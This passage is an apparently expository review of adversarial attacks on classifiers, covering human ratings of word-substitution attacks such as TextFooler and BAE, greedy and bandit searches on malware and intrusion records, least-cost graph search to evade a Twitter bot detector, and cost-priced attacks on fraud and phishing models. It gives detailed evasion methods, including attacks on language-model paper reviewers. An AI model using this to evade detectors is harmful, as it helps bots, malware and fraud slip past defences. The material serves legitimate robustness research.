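| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
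| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Texts that looked natural did not always keep their meaning. Readers suspected that a computer was involved less often with BAE's texts than with those of most other attacks, but they labelled BAE's texts correctly only slightly more often than chance. The words BERT suggested fitted the sentence but often changed its meaning. Readers could label the texts from the attack of Kuleshov and colleagues, but often suspected that a computer was involved.

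Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no linear relationship between the number of changed words and either whether readers gave the right label or what share of the changed words they could find. Readers did find texts with more changes more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original. However, the test combined attacks whose texts readers labelled correctly anywhere from 55% to 88% of the time, and differences that large could have hidden a weaker effect of the number of changes on labelling.

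The averages probably make typical attacks look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately included texts with up to 40% of the words changed. In the first part of the questionnaire, 78% of the judgements on TextFooler's texts concerned reviews with more than 20% of the words changed. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed about 17% of the words on average in short film reviews. FGA never changes more than 20%, which may partly explain its good ratings.

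### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, measured suspicion on a scale instead of with a yes-or-no question. Readers gave a text 1 if they were very confident that a human had written it unaltered, and 5 if they were very confident that a computer had altered it. The study collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences and of versions altered by four attacks. The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42. The average for TextFooler's texts, 2.24, was not significantly different from that of the originals.

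The share of texts that readers suspected depends on which scores count as suspicion. If only scores of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 percentage points either way, compared with 39 for Dyrmishi and colleagues and 38 for Morris and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues instead compare the 69% of all texts, altered and original, that scored above 1 with the 60% of altered texts that readers suspected in the 2023 study. The gap between altered and original texts is more informative because it accounts for how often readers suspect ordinary texts.

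They also found that suspicion was almost unrelated to how many words the two versions shared. One of their measures, ROUGE-1, compares individual words, so for one-for-one substitutions it is close to the share of words left unchanged. Its correlation with suspicion was −0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship. This appears to conflict with the 2023 result, but the newer study's texts had fewer changes. TextFooler's average ROUGE-1 score of 0.92 implies it changed roughly 8% of the words. The number of changes may matter to readers only when it varies widely.

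Tonni and colleagues also tried to limit suspicion directly, by training a model to predict the ratings and adding it to TextFooler as another filter. For 23 texts that the model had rated as suspicious, readers compared the versions made with and without the filter, and preferred the filtered version in 18 cases. The sample is small, but the filter is based on what readers notice rather than on the number of changes.

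Automatic scores can still be very misleading about meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did better on automatic measures than with human judges, who decided that only 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. This was a hard case, because 96% of these texts targeted a classifier already trained to resist attacks, and the attacker could delete words as well as replace them.

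Some researchers still rely on automatic scores alone to judge whether meaning survived. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports that TextFooler and BERT-Attack altered roughly 7–14% of the text. It concludes that most changes preserved the meaning because BERTScore, another automatic measure of similarity, stayed above 0.98. But in the data of Tonni and colleagues, TextFooler and BAE had almost identical BERTScores of 0.986 and 0.984, while readers in the 2023 survey labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly and only 55% of BAE's. The survey used different texts from Tonni and colleagues, but a measure that rates the two attacks so similarly is weak evidence that meaning survived.

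Only a few other studies ask people. *Q-FAKER* (2025) had four evaluators judge labels, meaning and naturalness. In 2026, Singh and colleagues wrote that GAversary often changes more words than competing attacks, but more subtly. Their example is a news text in which GAversary replaced "Congress" with "Senate", while BAE inserted a word to make "Congress senate". GAversary's version reads better, but it changes a fact, since the Senate is only one chamber of Congress.

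### The case for counting changes

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that human judgements are expensive and inefficient, so researchers use substitutes. Counting changed words costs almost nothing, while Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating of meaning. At that rate, ten ratings for each of 1,000 texts would cost $600 for one attack on one data set, and would cover only meaning.

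A count of changes is also reproducible, while human judges often disagree. On average, only about five of the ten workers in the 2020 study chose the most common answer. Studies can disagree too. Readers in 2023 suspected TextFooler's texts more often than BAE's, while readers in 2025 found BAE's more suspicious, and Tonni and colleagues do not know why.

Defenders of counting can also argue that a count does not need to measure meaning, because similarity filters do that separately. The tightened version of TextFooler partly supports this, since its texts scored close to 4 or higher for meaning. If the filters match human judgement, a count could be a fair way to compare how much different attacks change a text.

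Counts of changed words can be compared between attacks only if the attacks use the same filters. Morris and colleagues ran the searches from TextFooler and GeneticAttack with identical filters on film-review excerpts. The two searches changed 11.1% and 11.0% of the words with strict filters, and 18.9% and 17.2% with TextFooler's original filters. The filters therefore affected the count much more than the search did. However, strict filters do not necessarily reduce the number of changes an attacker needs. The attacks succeeded on only 10–12% of texts with these filters, and those were probably texts whose classification a few changes could flip anyway.

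### Attackers who do not need to hide

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question whether a real attacker would care about keeping changes small. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and convey the insult, and the insult still works if readers notice that the text looks odd. Chen and colleagues therefore give first priority to fooling the classifier, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries, and treat small changes and fluent language as secondary.

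*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already urged researchers to start from attacks on real systems, such as spammers' deliberate misspellings. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document. They know that someone has altered it and do not mind, as long as they can read it.

To test their argument, Chen and colleagues built a simple attack based partly on what real abusers do. Three people judged how well the harmful meaning survived in 100 texts per attack, on a scale from 0 to 2. On abusive posts, the simple attack scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. The simple attack preserved the message best even though it made by far the most edits, averaging more than 1,000 character edits per post, compared with 11 to 15 for TextFooler.

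The difference was smaller on fake product reviews, where the simple attack scored 1.78 and TextFooler 1.71. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, scored a perfect 2.00 with far fewer edits than the simple attack. An attack can therefore preserve a message with few edits, but making few edits does not guarantee that the message survives.

Other attackers do need to avoid suspicion. Tonni and colleagues note that a fake review fails if readers dismiss it as computer-generated, and that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors in phishing emails. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. The two groups disagree mainly about which attackers to study, and both want the changed text to still convey the attacker's message.

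Chen and colleagues also accept that small changes matter when researchers add altered texts to a classifier's training data. These texts normally keep their original labels, so "just memorable" would enter the training set as a negative review. When Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews, adding TextFooler's 7,382 altered texts slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding 825 texts from the tightened version slightly raised it. The second set's better texts may explain the difference, but that set was also much smaller. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust to attack.

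## Greedy search on categorical records outside text

Readers can judge whether an altered review still makes sense, but few could do the same for a list of 5,000 yes-or-no facts about a computer program. Such records consist of categorical features, each taking one of a fixed set of values with no natural order. A word in a text is also a categorical feature, with the vocabulary as its possible values, so an attack that swaps words can also swap diagnosis codes or entries in a security log. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) asked in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* when such attacks are solvable, given that finding the best one is NP-hard. Some of the same researchers worked on a follow-up, *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2023. In it, Bao, Han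 and colleagues aimed for an attack that works on any categorical record without knowledge of the field.

### Forward stepwise greedy search

The basic method is forward stepwise greedy search. A record has N features with M possible values each, and the attacker may change at most ε features. The score of a changed record is the highest confidence in any wrong label minus the confidence in the correct one, so a score above 0 means success. As Bao and colleagues describe it, the search goes like this:

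1. Start with the original record and an empty set of changed features.
2. Take each unchanged feature and each of its possible values, and test that value together with every subset of the changes made so far.
3. Keep the feature whose best test gives the highest score.
4. Stop if the score is above 0 or ε features have changed. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The greedy searches on text tested each new word only with all the earlier replacements in place. Testing it with subsets of the earlier changes as well lets the attacker drop one that no longer helps, so the best score can't fall as the set of features grows.

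The number of changes can depend on how a computer stores the record. Software often gives every possible value its own column, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the rest, so replacing one value alters two columns. Bao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting features. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which compares attacks on tables, reports the share of altered columns. It lists 99 categorical columns for the Adult census data, but these hold the answers to only eight questions, so two valid records can differ in at most 16 columns. PGD, an attack from image research, altered about half of the categorical columns, more than any change from one valid record to another could alter.

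### When greedy search comes close to the best attack

Lei and colleagues proved that the returns from each extra change diminish for two simplified classifiers, under strict conditions that included positive weights. In a 2022 preprint, Bao and colleagues call such conditions unrealistic and point out that returns need not diminish for an ordinary classifier.

Wang and colleagues used the weaker property behind the ratio γ, which measures how much of a joint gain the separate changes account for. They linked a classifier's "attackability" to its regularity, or roughly how smoothly its output responds to changes. The preprint spells out a condition of this kind. Suppose the attacker uses the gradient to predict the output after some changes, as if the classifier were linear. The size of the prediction error must lie between m/2 and M′/2 times the squared distance between the two versions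 of the record. If the output rises at least as much as predicted, then

γ ≥ (G + mk/2) / (G + M′k/2)

where k is the number of changes and G is the size of the gradient for the changed features. A large M′ means that the output can curve sharply, so the separate effects say little about the joint one.

Suppose, with invented values, that G = 0.6, m = 0.1 and k = 5. If M′ is 0.4, γ is at least 0.53, and greedy search is guaranteed about 41% of the best possible gain. If M′ is 1.6, the guarantee drops to 17%. The guarantee also weakens as the attacker makes more changes, falling to 29% when M′ is 0.4 and k = 20. When the output rises less than predicted, a different formula applies. Its result can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing.

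The condition excludes few classifiers, because a record has a finite number of versions and some value of M′ will nearly always satisfy it. The guarantee is useful only if that value is small. As with the 63% bound, an attack can meet the guarantee without flipping the label.

### Why the search becomes expensive

After t changes there are 2^t subsets to combine with every remaining feature and value. The total number of tests is

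Σ (N − t) · M · 2^t, summing over the rounds from t = 0

One of the data sets consists of reports from an intrusion prevention system, which watches a network for attacks. Each report has 20 log entries, and the attacker can replace each entry with any of 1,103 others. Five rounds of the search on one report would take 575,766 queries. Without the subsets, they would take 99,270, which is still a lot for one report.

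Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by using orthogonal matching pursuit. Their attack represents each category as a vector so that it can compute gradients, then searches only the features with the largest gradients. It still tests subsets of these features, so the computation also grows exponentially with the number of changes.

The replacement that Bao and colleagues propose, FEAT, keeps the gradient ranking and drops the subsets. It treats the choice of a feature as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. The attacker does the following:

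1. Rank the features by gradient and keep the top few.
2. Try changing each one, and record its reward, which is the score defined above plus 1.
3. Repeatedly change the feature with the highest value of B, updating the rewards each time.
4. After a few rounds, recompute the gradients and start again, until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on changes or time.

The value B balances past success against uncertainty:

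B = average reward + √(α · variance · log t / n) + (log t) / n

Here t is the number of trials so far, n is the number of trials for this feature, and α controls how much the attacker explores. Suppose the attacker has tried feature A four times with an average reward of 1.1, and feature B twice with an average of 0.9. If both variances are 0.01 and α is 4, A scores 1.68 and B scores 1.99, so the attacker tries B next despite its lower average.

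Bao and colleagues prove that the reward lost by trying inferior features grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The proof assumes that each feature's rewards are stable, although they can drift as the rest of the record changes. The researchers acknowledge this and report little drift over a few rounds for the ten most sensitive features.

### Measured savings

The researchers tested the attacks on four kinds of record:

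| Data set | Content of a record | Classifier and accuracy | Most features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | words, with a rating of one to five stars | LSTM, 61% | 6 |
| Intrusion reports | 20 log entries, with three threat levels | LSTM, 92% | 5 |
| Malware | 5,000 yes-or-no signatures of a program's behaviour | convolutional network, 94% | 14 |
| Health records | up to 200 visits, with 4,130 possible diagnosis codes | LSTM, 93% | 6 |

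The health classifier predicts heart failure. The next table gives the attack success rate, the average number of queries and the average time per record. FEAT-B is a version of FEAT that picks features at random instead of ranking them by gradient.

| Data set | Forward stepwise | Wang and colleagues | FEAT | FEAT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97%, 24,000, 0.52 s | 96%, 7,000, 1.25 s | 97%, 887, 0.14 s | 90%, 2,057, 0.14 s |
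| Intrusion | 80%, 37,000, 136 s | 77%, 127, 1.99 s | 92%, 111, 0.28 s | 74%, 2,500, 19.5 s |
| Malware | 88%, 213,256, 435 s | 80%, 27,758, 360 s | 91%, 5,923, 2.89 s | 87%, 9,959, 3.65 s |
| Health | 84%, 58,000, 482 s | 94%, 35, 27.5 s | 94%, 20, 0.35 s | 94%, 7,108, 167 s |

FEAT used between 27 and 2,900 times fewer queries than forward stepwise search and succeeded at least as often. But it needs the classifier's gradients, while forward stepwise search needs only the confidences. FEAT-B is the fairer comparison for an attacker without access to the gradients. It used 8 to 21 times fewer queries than forward stepwise search but succeeded less often on three of the four data sets. Each attack had a limit of 1,000 seconds per record, which may have cut off some of the slower searches.

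Small differences in these results mean little. When Bao and colleagues let the attacker change eight words in a Yelp review instead of six, the success rate of forward stepwise search fell from 97% to 95%, even though a larger limit cannot make the same search less successful. On intrusion reports, raising the limit from five to six nearly doubled the number of queries that search made, yet its average time fell from 136 to 56 seconds.

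These tables give only a limit on the number of changed features, but the query counts help estimate the actual number. For an intrusion report, the first round of forward stepwise search takes 22,060 tests and the first two rounds together take 63,974. An average of 37,000 therefore suggests that most successful attacks changed a single log entry. This fits a separate measurement in the preprint, where changing entry 19 shifted the classifier's confidence by more than 0.5 on average, while changing any other entry shifted it by less than 0.2. The classifier evidently relies heavily on one entry, but neither the number of changes nor the shift in confidence shows whether an attacker could control that entry, which depends on the network.

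### Two changes to a malware record

The malware classifier's sensitivity to the 5,000 signatures, by contrast, ranged only from 0.435 to 0.502, so confidence gives a search little basis for choosing among them. The choice can matter a great deal to the attacker, who cannot edit the record directly and has to change the program so that the analysis software produces a different record.

Imagine a program that steals passwords and uploads them to a server. Here are two possible changes to its record, with effort estimates that are only illustrations:

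| | "Creates a temporary file": no → yes | "Opens a network connection": yes → no |
|---|---|---|
| Modification count | 1 | 1 |
| Who could make the change | the author, or someone able to repackage the program | the author, by redesigning the program |
| Effort (illustration) | half an hour | 60 hours |
| Could the record exist? | yes | not if "uploads passwords" still says yes |

Suppose the first change alone would raise the confidence in "harmless" from 0.10 to 0.28, and the second alone would raise it to 0.30. Greedy search picks the second because it gains 0.02 more, even though the first takes only half an hour. The resulting record describes an impossible program, one that uploads data without a connection. The program's author could achieve a similar record that is possible by having another program send the passwords, which might take the 60 hours. That would also switch off the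 upload signature, bringing the number of changes to two.

The count can also exaggerate effort. An author might add one check that keeps the program idle whenever it detects a test environment. That check could switch off dozens of signatures at once, and each would count as a separate change.

### Forbidding a change and pricing it

Bao and colleagues note that forward stepwise search can take domain rules as a "plug-in". In the malware example, a rule could reject any record with an upload but no connection, and the search would continue with the remaining records. This is an advantage because the attacker can add such rules without redesigning the search.

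Attacks on tables often use filters of this kind. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers and found that attackers typically block changes to features that are either impossible or prohibitively costly to alter. A birth date is an example of the first kind. Blocking both kinds treats a very high cost as if it were infinite. The filter also leaves every permitted change at the same price:

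cost of a change = 1 if the rules allow it, and infinite if they do not

A list of the hours each change takes would instead assign 0.5 hours to the temporary file and 60 to the redesign. The attacker could then choose changes by their gain per hour and stop when the available hours ran out. One attack in the review does part of this, weighting each feature by how hard it is to modify.

Even a stricter filter applies to each change separately, whereas a budget limits the total effort. Suppose a rule forbids any change that takes more than eight hours. Under the malware limit of 14 changes, an attacker could still make 14 changes of seven hours each, for a total of 98 hours, but an attack that needs only one change of nine hours would be rejected.

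Bao and colleagues leave out domain knowledge because writing rules for each type of intrusion takes expensive investigation, and nobody can write them in advance for an unknown attack. Estimating the effort each change takes would be harder still, since someone must first establish which changes are possible.

A test that ignores which changes are feasible and how much effort each takes can also be useful to a defender. If no set of five changes, feasible or not, fools a classifier, then no feasible set of five will. But the test does not cover an attacker who makes eight half-hour changes, even though those four hours are less than a tenth of the time the single redesign takes.

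## Evading a Twitter bot detector at least cost

A rule can forbid a change but can't assign different costs to the changes it permits. Kulynych and colleagues use a transformation graph to represent both which changes are allowed and what each one costs, then search it for the attack with the lowest total cost. They tested this on a detector of automated Twitter accounts (bots) and on a classifier that predicts which websites people visit.

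### Changes as steps in a graph

Each node in the graph is a possible input, such as a Twitter account with a certain age and number of replies. Edges lead from it to every input the attacker can produce from it in one step, and each edge's weight is the cost of that step. Edges have a direction, so the graph can represent an attacker who can add likes to an account but not remove them.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any path from the original input to one that fools the classifier. Lowd and Meek used the term for a single figure for a whole spam filter, measured from the ideal sales pitch. Kulynych and colleagues calculated it separately for each account.

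Two attacks with the same number of steps can have very different costs. In trickster's *Guide*, the manual for the researchers' software, a toy detector labels an account as a bot if it has fewer likes than tweets. The example account has 15 tweets and 5 likes. Deleting a tweet costs 1 and gaining a like costs 10, so the account can evade the detector by deleting ten tweets at a cost of 10 or by gaining ten likes at a cost of 100.

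The attack with the fewest steps can also cost more than a longer one. Suppose a detector gives an account a raw score of −1.4 and labels it human if the score rises above 0. The attacker can make each of four changes once, and their effects add up. All the figures are invented:

| Change | Price | Rise in score | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy replies | $10 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Buy retweets | $2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
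| Buy likes | $1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Post links | $1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Buying replies flips the label in one step for $10. Buying likes and retweets takes two steps but costs only $3, which is the minimal adversarial cost.

### One search with different settings

Kulynych and colleagues treat most attacks on text, malware and other discrete inputs as versions of one search. The search keeps a queue of inputs, each with a score. It takes out the input with the lowest score and stops if that input fools the classifier. Otherwise, it adds every input that is one step away and repeats. The versions differ in how they calculate the score and how many inputs they keep:

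| Search | Score | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | cost so far | all |
| A* (pronounced "A-star") | cost so far + estimated remaining cost | all |
| Weighted A* | cost so far + ε × estimated remaining cost | all |
| Greedy best-first | estimate of how far away success is | all |
| Beam search | any of these | the best B |
| Hill climbing | any of these | the best one |

The cost so far has to include every step from the original input. The paper's summary of the scores adds only the cost of the latest step, which would not be enough for A* to find the least-cost attack.

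The greedy attack on "Dull plot, weak acting" is hill climbing that uses the classifier's confidence to estimate how close the attacker is to success. Kulynych and colleagues classify DeepWordBug as hill climbing and HotFlip as beam search. Yoo and colleagues describe greedy search as beam search that keeps one text, and found that keeping more texts raised both the success rate and the number of queries. Evolutionary attacks do not fit this scheme because they create new texts by combining two existing ones.

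Keeping more candidates doesn't help if the score leaves out prices. In the invented example, a search guided only by confidence immediately chooses the $10 replies because they raise the score most, and beam search would do the same with any number of candidates. Choosing the largest rise per dollar, as Kireev and colleagues later did, leads to likes and then retweets, for $3.

Uniform-cost search always finds the least-cost attack because it considers inputs in order of cost. But it also spends time on low-cost changes that barely help, such as posting links, and the number of inputs can be enormous. The estimate of 36 years for a full search overstates the problem, though, because it counts all 4^30 possible sequences of 30 steps, and many sequences lead to the same account. The toy detector behind the estimate has two features, so allowing up to 30 steps in either direction for each gives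 only 61 × 61 = 3,721 accounts. The detector in the experiment has 11 numeric features with up to 20 ranges each, plus six apps that an account may or may not use. That allows up to about 10^16 accounts, which would take five months to search at a nanosecond each.

### Why A* finds the cheapest attack

A* reduces the work by estimating how much more the attacker will have to spend. The estimate, called a heuristic, must never be higher than the true remaining cost. In the example, no change raises the score by more than 0.60 per dollar, so closing a gap of 1.4 must cost at least 1.4 / 0.60 = $2.33. The same calculation gives these scores:

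| Account after adding | Spent so far | Estimated remaining cost | A* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $0 | $2.33 | $2.33 |
| likes | $1 | $1.33 | $2.33 |
| retweets | $2 | $0.83 | $2.83 |
| likes and retweets | $3 | $0 | $3.00 |
| links | $1 | $2.17 | $3.17 |
| replies | $10 | $0 | $10.00 |

A* first expands the original account, meaning that it looks up the account's possible next steps. It then expands the account with likes and the one with retweets. The next account in the queue has both and fools the detector, so the search stops at $3 after three expansions. Uniform-cost search would expand at least five accounts, including the one with links and the one with likes and links.

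The same reasoning works for any graph. Let c* be the minimal adversarial cost. Until the search ends, the queue contains some input on a cheapest path, and that input's score is at most c* because the heuristic never overestimates. A successful attack that costs more than c* has a score above c*, so A* cannot choose it first. If the heuristic overestimated the remaining cost as $12 for both the account with likes and the one with retweets, A* would start with links and return a $4 attack that combines links, likes and retweets.

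For the bot detector, Kulynych and colleagues estimate the remaining cost by ignoring the limits on what an account can look like. They calculate the distance from the account to the detector's decision boundary as if every feature could take any value. The real path can't be shorter than this, just as a road can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends. For a linear classifier with raw score f(x) and weights wᵢ, and with distance measured by adding up the changes in all the coordinates, the formula is

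r(x) = |f(x)| / max |wᵢ|

This is the distance to the point where the label flips. An attacker who wants a higher confidence has further to go.

### How many steps the detector withstood

Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, 1,160 for training and 129 for testing. Their detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a confidence. It classified 88% of accounts correctly, compared with 65% for a random baseline. They attacked the 41 test accounts that the detector labelled as bots.

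The researchers divided each numeric feature into up to 20 ranges with similar numbers of accounts. One step moves one feature to the next range up or down, or adds one app to or removes one from the list of apps that posted the account's tweets. Each range has its own column, so moving to the next range switches one column off and another on. This gives each step a distance of 2, so they divide the total distance by two to count the changes.

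On average, the attacker needed 2.2 changes (standard deviation 1.6) to flip the label and 3.9 (standard deviation 2.7) to make the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human. These averages are provably the lowest possible for this graph.

The main experiment therefore still counts changes, although the graph could give changes different weights. It counts steps instead of altered features, so moving one feature up by three ranges counts as three changes. The number of altered features could be lower than 2.2.

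In the published examples, edits that each count as one change can take very different amounts of effort. One attack raised an account's replies from 0–1 to 2, which takes one or two replies. It also raised the account's age from 1,178–1,269 days to 1,270–1,384 days, which could mean waiting anywhere from one day to three months. In another example, the number of tweets fell from 56–766 to 28–55, so the attacker would have to delete between 1 and 711 tweets.

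The graph also includes steps that no attacker could take with an existing account, such as reducing its age. Each step changes only one feature, so a step can remove an app from the list without reducing the separate count of apps. A real attacker may therefore need more steps than the calculated minimum, but never fewer if the graph includes every step they can take.

An attacker who could not examine this detector might attack a similar one and reuse the altered accounts. Kulynych and colleagues tested their altered accounts on four other models. Accounts changed just enough to flip the original detector's label evaded the other models 38–74% of the time, while those it misclassified with 75% confidence did so 84–100% of the time. An attacker can therefore improve the odds of evading an unknown detector by making more changes.

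### Comparison with continuous robustness

The continuous distance r(x) is also commonly used on its own to measure robustness, especially for images, but it can make a detector look much more fragile than it is. Kulynych and colleagues found that the minimal cost in the graph was up to 26 times higher than r(x) for flipping the label, and up to 486 times higher for reaching 75% confidence.

The gap arises because the continuous measure allows impossible accounts. Suppose an account's raw score is −0.3 and the largest weight is 1.5. Changing one column by 0.2 would bring the score to zero, but a column that records whether an account falls in a certain range can only be 0 or 1. Moving the account to another range changes two such columns, so the smallest real step has a distance of 2, ten times as much.

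The figures of 26 and 486 are maximums, so they are not typical of most accounts. If the raw score in this example were −0.003 instead of −0.3, the ratio would be 1,000, even though one step might still be enough.

### Relaxing the guarantee

A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search when the goal was only to flip the label, but it was not always faster, because calculating the heuristic takes time. Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a number ε greater than 1, which favours accounts that seem close to success. The attack it finds costs at most ε times the minimum.

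Setting ε to 5 made the search about a thousand times faster, while guaranteeing that attacks would cost at most five times the minimum. In practice, for every value of ε that Kulynych and colleagues tested, up to 10, all the attacks that only flipped the label had the minimal cost. A few of those that aimed for 75% confidence cost more, by at most 20%.

Hill climbing did equally well, although it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum-cost attack. This is not very surprising, because changes to different features add up in a logistic regression's raw score and every step costs the same. Greedy search was also the best attack on the naive Bayes spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues when all words had the same cost. Hill climbing can still fail against the bot detector if a feature has to pass through an unhelpful range to reach a helpful one. The search does need some guidance, since A* with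 a random heuristic found attacks that cost up to 11 times the minimum.

For nonlinear classifiers, calculating the exact distance to the boundary often takes a lot of computation. Kulynych and colleagues tried a gradient-based approximation on a support vector machine with a curved boundary. The approximation can overestimate the remaining cost, so the guarantee no longer applies, but every attack they found still had the minimal cost. The search expanded fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, but it saved time only when ε was greater than 2.

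### Prices in dollars

Kulynych and colleagues then replaced the count with prices from online services. In 2018, these charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet, so one reply cost as much as 80 likes. The attacker could change only four features, namely the numbers of tweets and replies and the average likes and retweets per tweet, and could only increase them. The cost of a step was the price of reaching the bottom of the next range. These are the results:

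| Goal | Accounts that could evade | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the label | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The costs cover only accounts for which an attack exists, which is why the highest cost is lower for the harder goal. For any given account, reaching 75% confidence costs at least as much as flipping the label, so the account that cost $281.60 to flip must have had no attack that reached 75%. The two averages also describe different groups, of roughly 29 and 8 accounts.

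The detector's weakness looks much less uniform when attacks are measured in dollars than when their changes are counted. The cheapest successful attack cost about two cents and the most expensive about 14,000 times as much, whereas attacks in the main experiment took 2.2 changes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Kulynych and colleagues do not report how many changes the attacks measured in dollars took, so it is unclear how often the cheapest way to evade the detector used more changes than necessary.

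No attack succeeded for 30% of the accounts, which must have been due to the restrictions on which features the attacker could change and in which direction. Prices cannot explain these failures, because the attacker had no spending limit. Accounts to which the detector assigned at least an 80% probability of being bots could rarely evade it. Isolating the effect of the prices would have required running the restricted attack with equal prices as well.

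In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) varied costs and restrictions separately. They used uniform-cost search to find the lowest-cost way to disguise a phishing website from each of four detectors. Costs are estimates of effort. A change that takes up to a day costs 1, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up web traffic, costs 4. With all 30 features, the median minimal cost was 2 for every detector.

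For the one detector tested with different costs, doubling the cost of the easy changes doubled the median evasion cost to 4. Doubling or halving the cost of the slow changes left the median at 2, because the lowest-cost attacks seldom used them. When some of the slow changes were blocked in a version with eight features, 17–19% of websites could no longer evade three of the detectors within a budget of 18, while the median for the rest stayed at 2. Greedy search did well with these unequal costs. With all the features, a budget of 2 and a limit of 50 to 500 queries, the share of websites that failed to evade detection was at most eight percentage points higher than with exact search.

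Unequal prices also make A* harder to use. The distance behind the heuristic gives every step a length of 2, so it would greatly overestimate the remaining cost if some steps cost only $0.025. Kulynych and colleagues used uniform-cost search for the dollar prices and suggested a weighted distance as future work. For a linear classifier with a fixed price aᵢ for each unit of feature i, that distance would be

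|f(x)| / max (|wᵢ| / aᵢ)

This is the rise-per-dollar calculation from the invented example. Lowd and Meek chose which feature to change using the same ratio of influence to cost.

In *URET*, a toolkit that also treats attacks as graph search, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) object that such distances are poorly suited to categorical features. There is no natural distance between two card types, and some switches may cost more than others. The objection applies to the heuristic, and the graph can still give each switch its own cost. But without a good heuristic, the attacker must use a slower search or give up the guarantee.

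### Hiding website visits with extra packets

In the second test, the person making the adversarial examples is protecting their own privacy. Website fingerprinting is a way to guess which site someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted data packets, without reading their contents. A censor could use it to block connections to banned sites, even when people use the anonymity network Tor.

Kulynych and colleagues trained a classifier to tell visits to 90 censored websites from visits to 5,000 other popular sites, with 97.8% accuracy. They then took 577 recorded visits that the classifier had flagged, averaging 1,750 packets each, and altered them. At each step, they could only add a dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two existing ones, because removing packets would damage the page.

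Each dummy packet had a cost of 1, so the total cost was again a count. Here the count is a reasonable measure of the burden on the user, because every extra packet uses bandwidth and adds some delay. The researchers could not use their distance-based heuristic, because adding a packet does not change the classifier's processed totals by a fixed amount. Instead, they used hill climbing guided by the classifier's confidence, which requires no knowledge of the classifier's internals.

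Hill climbing fooled the classifier on every visit, in 0.8 seconds on average. It added 12 packets on average, less than 1% of the traffic, and never more than 52. Four existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and three of them hid only 70–80% of the visits. In five cases, an existing defence added fewer packets than hill climbing, but it failed to hide the visit each time.

The bot results are proven minimums, but these counts come from hill climbing, which gives no guarantee of how close they are to the true minimum. Kulynych and colleagues nonetheless call them a tight upper bound on the cost of a successful defence.

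The comparison also favours hill climbing, which could query the classifier and work on a complete recording, whereas a browser would have to add packets while the page was still loading. Kulynych and colleagues did not test the altered visits on other classifiers, and a censor could retrain the classifier on those visits. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) warns that defences can look strong against a fixed classifier and become much less effective when the attacker adapts. Against a retrained classifier, a user might need far more than 12 extra packets.

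## Fraud and credit models: pricing each change

Only one experiment in the bot-detection study used dollar prices. Two of the study's researchers, Bogdan Kulynych and Carmela Troncoso, later worked with Klim Kireev on attacks that use prices throughout, and tested them on payment fraud, loan applications and bots. Kireev and colleagues argue that the usual requirement for an adversarial example, that a person should not notice the change, means little for tabular data. It is unclear whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as noticeable. A fraudster cares what the change costs and may not care whether anyone would notice it.

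Their related objection is that counts treat every change alike. In their prices for payment records, a new card costs 200 times as much as a new device type. Attacks on text, such as the Greedy Attack of Yang and colleagues, instead limit how many words or sentences may change.

### Costs, gains and profit

The attacker looks for a feasible record x′ that the classifier mislabels and whose modular cost c(x, x′) is within a budget. The cost of a change can depend on both the old and the new value, so raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. Kireev and colleagues do not require x′ to keep the meaning of the original, because a fraudulent payment that is feasible and within budget is a threat whatever it looks like.

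A single budget for all records ignores the fact that some are worth more than others. The second version of the attack therefore limits utility instead of cost:

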